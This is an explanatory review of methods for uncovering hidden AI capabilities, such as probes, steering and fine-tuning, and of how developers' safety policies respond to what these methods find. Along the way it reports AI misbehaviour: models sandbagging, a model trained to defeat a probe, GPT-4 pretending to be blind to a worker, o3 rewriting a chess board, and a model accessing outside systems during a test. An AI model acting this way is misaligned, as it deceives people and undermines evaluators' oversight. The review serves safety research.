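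The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and the researchers could test only a few. Villuri and colleagues show how much the choice of score matters. Their small model always answered "yes", but its output score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" by more when the conclusion was valid. This difference gave an AUROC of 0.887, not far below the probe's 0.964. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the output scores gave an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989. An evaluator who read the probabilities, as Hu and Levy did, would have found most of this knowledge without a probe.

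However, a misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked. So their finding is still good evidence of hidden knowledge, at least in models of that size.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, suggest that a better prompt may bring out much of what seems hidden. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, which does not contain the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them when asked questions without time to reason. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had otherwise failed to recall.

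Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions. Even so, a passage that does not contain the answer seems a reasonable prompt by Greenblatt and colleagues' standard, which means many of these facts are latent capabilities that an evaluator could find by prompting alone.

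A probe should be more useful when a model is withholding answers. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted a police test that presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones. Its probe compares a model's activations for each option in a multiple-choice question and picks the option the model seems to recognise as correct. The probe needed only ten questions with known answers to work well.

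Dingeto tried the probe on two models that other researchers had trained to hide knowledge of hazardous subjects. On questions with hidden answers, the probe found the right option 93% of the time in a password-locked model and 90% in one with circuit breaking, a kind of model that had been hard to unlock with steering. On questions that the models could not answer, it found the right option about 30% of the time. Dingeto separately used a training method meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The probe's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% it scored on questions the model had never been able to answer.

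The probe could thus distinguish a model that was hiding answers from one that no longer seemed to have them. But a low score does not prove that the knowledge is permanently lost, since a little fine-tuning can sometimes restore it. Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the probe. The probe's accuracy fell to the level for unknown questions, although the model could still answer 71% correctly when given its trigger.

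### Knowledge that developers left out of training

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used probes on Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences. As a safety measure, its developers had left a large group of viruses, including those that infect people, out of its training data. Wei and colleagues tested whether the model's activations could still help someone predict properties of these viruses.

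Evo 2's probabilities were almost no help in predicting one such property. A linear probe on the unaltered model did about as well as a comparison model whose training data included these viruses, and clearly better than a probe on Llama, a language model not trained on genetic sequences. Both probes were trained on the same examples, so Evo 2's advantage must have come from its activations.

It is less clear that Evo 2 had learnt the excluded knowledge. The researchers trained the probe on measurements from the excluded viruses and, in this test, evaluated it on examples from the same set of viruses. The probe might have drawn on a general understanding of genetics in Evo 2 and learnt from the measurements how to apply it to these viruses. The correlations were also modest, and Wei and colleagues say their findings do not show that the model poses a real-world threat.

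Evo 2's weights are public, so anyone with suitable data could train a similar probe, whether or not the model itself ever uses the information. If a task requires only a single prediction, the model and probe together can do it. But most dangerous tasks also require someone or something to act on the predictions.

### Does the model use the information?

Researchers can make three different claims about information that a probe finds:

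- The information is present in the model's activations.
- The model's own computation uses it.
- The model could carry out a whole task with it.

A successful probe is evidence only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. When Dingeto added the probe's direction for a wrong option to the activations, the model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction therefore affects the model's choice, but a test that removed it did not establish that the model needs it.

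The best direction for reading information from a model is often a poor one for changing its output. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, where the first is the strength of a concept plus some unrelated noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. But the second number has nothing to do with the concept, so steering along the probe's direction would also change something irrelevant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 cases, the best steering direction either matched the best probe's direction or was closer to the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text.

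Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why a direction that a probe can read may have little effect. They measure how far a small change to an activation raises the total probability of words that express a concept, and show that

change in probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the change affects the model's output scores, regardless of which words it affects. Alignment is a correlation between −1 and 1 that shows whether the change raises the scores of the concept's words. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability the model already gives those words. It falls from 0.5 when P is 0.5 to about 0.01 when P is 0.0001, so the same change would have only a fiftieth of the effect.

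In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of an intervention by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, the intervention could make the concept's words less likely. Capacity was concentrated in about 1% of an activation's dimensions, so a probe can easily rely on directions that barely affect the output. Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. These probes were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones (90.4% versus 93.8%), but steering with them worked 17% to 118% better, depending on the model.

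The effect also varied with context. One prompt said that box A was blue and box B was green, then asked for the colour of box A. Adding a direction for "green" at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the answer as adding it at the end of the prompt, where its alignment was much lower. A single failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model never uses a piece of information. This is especially relevant to sandbagging, because a model that suppresses an answer may give it a probability close to zero, which a small intervention would barely change.

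A successful intervention can also mislead, because it may switch on a pathway that the model does not normally use. Shafran and Geva's measure also concerns only the probability of particular words, such as those that express refusal. Showing that a model uses its information about security flaws would require a broader test, such as checking whether changing that information alters which parts of a program the model attacks.

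### Why a task of many steps needs more

Even if a model uses a piece of information, it may be unable to complete a task that depends on it. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the models answered 21.2% of questions correctly when they gave their most likely answer. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised this only to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list wherever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. The probe could often use information inside the models to identify a correct answer that they had not generated, even though the answers were only names.

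In a cyberattack, the model has to think of each step itself rather than choose it from a list, carry it out, keep track of what it has learnt and notice when something has gone wrong. Small weaknesses add up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and a model completes each one with a probability of 0.95, it will complete all 20 about 36% of the time. At 0.8 per step, the figure is about 1%. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that can recover from its mistakes will do better, but a probe that detects flaws in programs does not test whether the model can recover.

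An evaluator therefore has to let a model attempt a whole task, or a safe substitute that requires the same abilities, to support the claim that the model could carry it out. Dingeto's probe cannot replace such a test because it needs a set of candidate answers, and a long plan has too many possible versions to list.

Infants similarly show some knowledge through looking that they don't show through reaching. A probe is even further from action than looking is, because the infant does the looking, while researchers use the probe to turn the model's activations into an answer.

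## How strong must the evidence be before an evaluator acts on it?

Fine-tuning, steering and probing can each miss an ability, or appear to find one that the model lacks. A single result therefore only raises or lowers the probability that the model has the ability. The size of that change depends on how common the ability is among similar models, how often the method detects it when it is present, and how often the method gives a false alarm.

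Suppose an evaluator uses a detection method on 1,000 similar models, 100 of which have a dangerous ability. The method detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 20% of those that don't. It therefore flags 90 models with the ability and 180 without it. Only a third of the flagged models have the ability, because so many more models lack it than have it.

| Result | Models with the ability | Models without it | Chance that a model with this result has the ability |
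|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Two positives from independent methods | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| One negative | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |

Two methods are independent here if, once we know whether a model has the ability, the result of one method does not help predict the result of the other.

The 1.4% depends heavily on the probability assumed before the test that the model has the ability. If that probability were 50%, one negative result would lower it to 11% and one positive result would raise it to 82%. Nobody knows the right starting probability for a new model, although the performance of slightly weaker models gives some idea.

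### Methods that fail together

Two methods often share a flaw. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model, separately steers it, and scores both attempts on the same multiple-choice test. On O'Brien and colleagues' original biology test, a model could score well above chance by always choosing the longest answer, so a model that had learned to do this could produce a false alarm with both methods.

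If the second method repeats three quarters of the first method's 180 false alarms, it flags 135 of those models instead of 36. A model that tests positive on both methods then has a 38% chance of having the ability, which is only slightly higher than after one positive.

Two methods can also miss the same ability. For example, a probe and a steering direction may both come from the same pairs of texts, and both may fail if the pairs are badly chosen. Suppose the first method clears 730 models, of which ten have the ability and 720 lack it. The second method then misses eight of those ten and correctly clears 576 of the 720. A model cleared by both methods still has a 1.4% chance of having the ability, the same as after the first method alone. If the two methods' errors were independent, the chance would have fallen to 0.2%.

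A second method is therefore most useful when it would go wrong for different reasons. Running a flawed test many more times doesn't help.

### Error rates measured on locked models

Researchers can estimate how often a method detects hidden abilities by trying it on password-locked models. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that these models all underperform by design, and that a model that underperforms for some other reason may respond differently to the same method.

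Results vary even among artificial locks. Le and colleagues' steering recovered nearly all of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, but only 44% in one that other researchers had locked.

Suppose a method detects 90% of artificially hidden abilities but only 50% of naturally hidden ones, with the same false-alarm rate for both. If an evaluator used the 90% rate for a naturally hidden ability, they would estimate a 1.4% chance that the model has it after one negative result, when the chance is 6.5%. After one positive result, they would estimate 33% when the chance is 22%.

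Redwood Research thinks tests on varied kinds of underperformance would ease much of this worry, because there is also a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to work. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so a few examples should be enough to teach it, whatever made the model sandbag. This argument is plausible for sandbagging but doesn't apply to Park and colleagues' image generators, in which nothing was suppressing the ability.

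Even with more varied tests, researchers could check only whether a method restores performance to a level they have already seen. If a model can do something that nobody has seen it do, they have no figure to compare the result with.

The false-alarm rate is harder to measure, because researchers need models known to lack the ability. O'Brien and colleagues made some by filtering the training data, but those models are small and the filtering covered only one subject.

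### How costs affect the decision

Let p be the chance that the model has the ability, M the cost of missing a real one and F the cost of responding to one that isn't there. If the response would fully prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which takes two independent positive results to pass. If missing an ability is 50 times as harmful as responding needlessly, the threshold falls to about 2%. One positive is then far more than enough to justify acting, and one negative, which leaves a 1.4% chance that the ability is present, only just justifies doing nothing. But if the method detects only half of naturally hidden abilities, the chance after a negative is 6.5%, and the evaluator should act despite the negative result.

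For the most dangerous abilities, M could be very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

How strong the evidence must be depends on what the evaluator would do in response. A weak suspicion can justify another week of testing because that costs little. Abandoning a finished model costs much more, so it needs better evidence.

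### Proving that a model could not do worse

People who mainly fear missing a dangerous ability want an evaluation to set an upper limit on the harm a model could do, which is how Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation. The evaluator chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden weaknesses a model inserts into a company's code each month, and builds a similar but safe task. The evaluator then tries to get the model's best performance on that task and uses it to estimate the most harm the model could do in real use.

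When the danger comes from human attackers, a team of testers can stand in for them. If 100 full-time contractors cannot get a model to help with an attack, a lone terrorist with fewer skills probably cannot either.

A model that underperforms on its own is harder to test. Redwood Research argues that prompting is enough if whatever causes the underperformance would also appear during ordinary training, where developers would remove it. For example, if developers train a version to comply with all requests and include some dangerous tasks in the training, it should lose any general reluctance to do such tasks. But a model might sandbag only on a few important tasks that never came up in training.

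The evaluator could argue that such selective sandbagging is unlikely, perhaps because the model cannot work out how to do it or because its scores fit the trend from earlier models. Redwood Research judged that models at the time could not do it. Evaluators have to reconsider that judgement for every stronger model, especially now that some models can tell a test from real use.

Otherwise, the evaluator has to fine-tune the model for the dangerous ability. Suppose the evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, and one of the test tasks is to cooperate secretly with another AI model. If the model sandbags only on that task, training on the other five may not affect the sandbagging. If the evaluator moves the task into the training set, the model may learn the ability from the training.

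An upper limit can also be much higher than anything the model would do. A developer deciding whether release is safe can accept that, but quoting the limit as a measurement of the model's ability would be a mistake.

### Seeing too much in a few striking cases

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) warn against the opposite error. They compare research on AI scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

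Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to make new meanings. But researchers of the period mostly recorded the most impressive examples, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herb Terrace began with high hopes for the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded every interaction and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim to make the right ones. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange, which he could have produced by signing until he got one.

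Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in studies of scheming. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

In a study of sandbagging, the researchers told or trained the models to give wrong answers on dangerous subjects, so the results could mean only that models follow instructions. In another study, the researchers counted an unexpected chess move as a possible attempt to cheat, although it might just have been a bad move. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that study's main finding about o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games.

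These criticisms apply more to claims about what models tend to do than to claims about what they can do. One working exploit written without help shows that a model can write an exploit, but one lie does not show that it tends to lie. The sandbagging study is likewise good evidence that models can underperform selectively when told to. Evaluators still have to check whether the model had help, because if a researcher supplied the plan, the result does not show that the model could have done the whole task alone.

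Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that researchers should accept almost any evidence of scheming because scheming would be so dangerous. They reply that letting the stakes influence how researchers judge evidence leads to groupthink and confirmation bias, and that unreliable claims damage the whole field.

Both sides can be right, because the stakes should affect M and F but not p. An evaluator who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a catastrophic ability may have good reason to add safeguards, but should still report the chance as 5% rather than announce that the model has the ability.

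### Checking failures as carefully as successes

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell sets out six principles for testing AI:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human traits in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and use control experiments to test other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
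4. Investigate how the system produces its answers.
5. Distinguish competence from performance.
6. Study the errors, and welcome negative results.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the third principle to puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had done about as well as people on similar puzzles. When Mitchell and Lewis rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. Mitchell and Lewis concluded that the models' analogical reasoning was not robust.

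Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original result, replied that a rearranged alphabet forces the model to count letters, which the models did badly without a program to help (described in Millière and Rathkopf, 2024, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*). People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the alphabet. An evaluator could test this explanation by letting the model count with a program. If its score recovered, the altered puzzles had mainly been testing its counting.

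Millière and Rathkopf think AI researchers doubt a model's successes much more readily than its failures. They argue that bad scores are uncertain evidence, just like good ones, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

One such reason is too little computation. An experimental model that refines its answer internally had to fill in a blank in a short passage. In the passage, someone made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model ranked "jars" higher after a few steps of processing, but after more steps it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher.

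A capability can also stay hidden because other processes in the same network interfere with it. In one experiment, a small network learnt a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered. Its scores on new problems stayed low until further training removed the memorised answers. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have concluded that the network had not yet learnt the method.

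Millière and Rathkopf also criticise the habit of dismissing a model's success because it does not solve the problem as a person would. That difference matters less for dangerous capabilities, because an exploit that works is dangerous however the model found it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes countering claims that a model understands by showing that a system without any real understanding can match its score. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities instead needs to know whether the model's method would also work outside the test.

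*Running cognitive evaluations on large language models* (Ivanova, 2023) describes how evaluations can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. One study reported that GPT-3.5 could understand false beliefs, because it correctly answered 90% of questions about stories such as one in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". After a critic found that the model failed when the bag was transparent, the study added stories in which the character's belief was true, and the score fell to 35%.

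In the opposite case, researchers reported that language models could not handle verb agreement in certain complicated sentences that people managed. But the people had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher gave a different model some example sentences in its prompt, that model did better than the people had.

In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Frank (2023) proposes that methods from developmental psychology, alongside the usual computational ones, can help researchers find out what lies behind a model's behaviour. Ivanova's two cases illustrate that such methods are useful against both errors. The true-belief stories corrected an overestimate, and giving the model some of the help that people had received corrected an underestimate.

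### What evaluators and developers require

The most widely used elicitation methods still work from outside the model. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, software tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds and having copies of a model criticise one another, but not fine-tuning, steering or probing.

The protocol addresses some of the problems that Mitchell and Summerfield raise. AISI's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaked test data and report negative results. They also consider which attackers would have the skill and computing power to use each technique. This helps connect a score to a real threat, but a list of techniques without fine-tuning leaves out something an attacker with the model's weights could do.

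Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not require a particular elicitation method. An early version gave specific rules, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic replaced them in October 2024 with more general requirements, including matching the efforts attackers would probably make, because it had found that specific methods can soon become outdated. The current policy mentions interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as part of assessing how models tend to behave, but does not require it in tests for hidden abilities.

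Under its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI plans to combine cheap tests that it can run often with less frequent, more rigorous ones. Treating results as a lower bound fits the evidence on tokens and scaffolds, where more effort has often raised scores. A low score therefore does not establish the upper limit that Redwood Research wants, unless the developer can explain why more effort would not raise the score.

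Developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that developers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties under the Act since August 2026. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

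The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter to have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Whether a model is similarly safe depends partly on whether the two models perform similarly on benchmarks. The second exemption is risky because two models with the same scores under ordinary prompting may have different latent capabilities.

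### What a positive finding triggers

OpenAI has two main thresholds, High and Critical. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but that none had reached High in AI self-improvement.

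OpenAI's next decision was a response to evidence that was not yet conclusive. On August 7, after a few days of tests on a model called Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had a Critical ability in cybersecurity. It then gathered more evidence, and on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each stage.

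Between the two announcements, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cyber test, so the capability finding may not have been the only reason for the pause.

Later that September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show that continuing was safe enough rather than rely on a lack of proof that the model was dangerous.

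Anthropic has moved away from automatic responses. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it originally promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the model had crossed a threshold and the required safeguards were ready.

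Anthropic rewrote its AI safety policy in February 2026. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says the company was concerned about a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds, which had been less clear signals for the whole industry to act than it had hoped.

Anthropic's current policy still links safeguards to a model's abilities. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain filters on what the model will do, control who can use it without those filters, and keep testing for ways around them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which must explain why the benefits justify those risks.

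A delay, however, now depends partly on other companies. Suppose Anthropic finds that a model can fully automate the work of Anthropic's researchers. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building such a model, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It makes a similar promise if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. If a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, Anthropic does not commit to a delay, but says it would strongly consider one.
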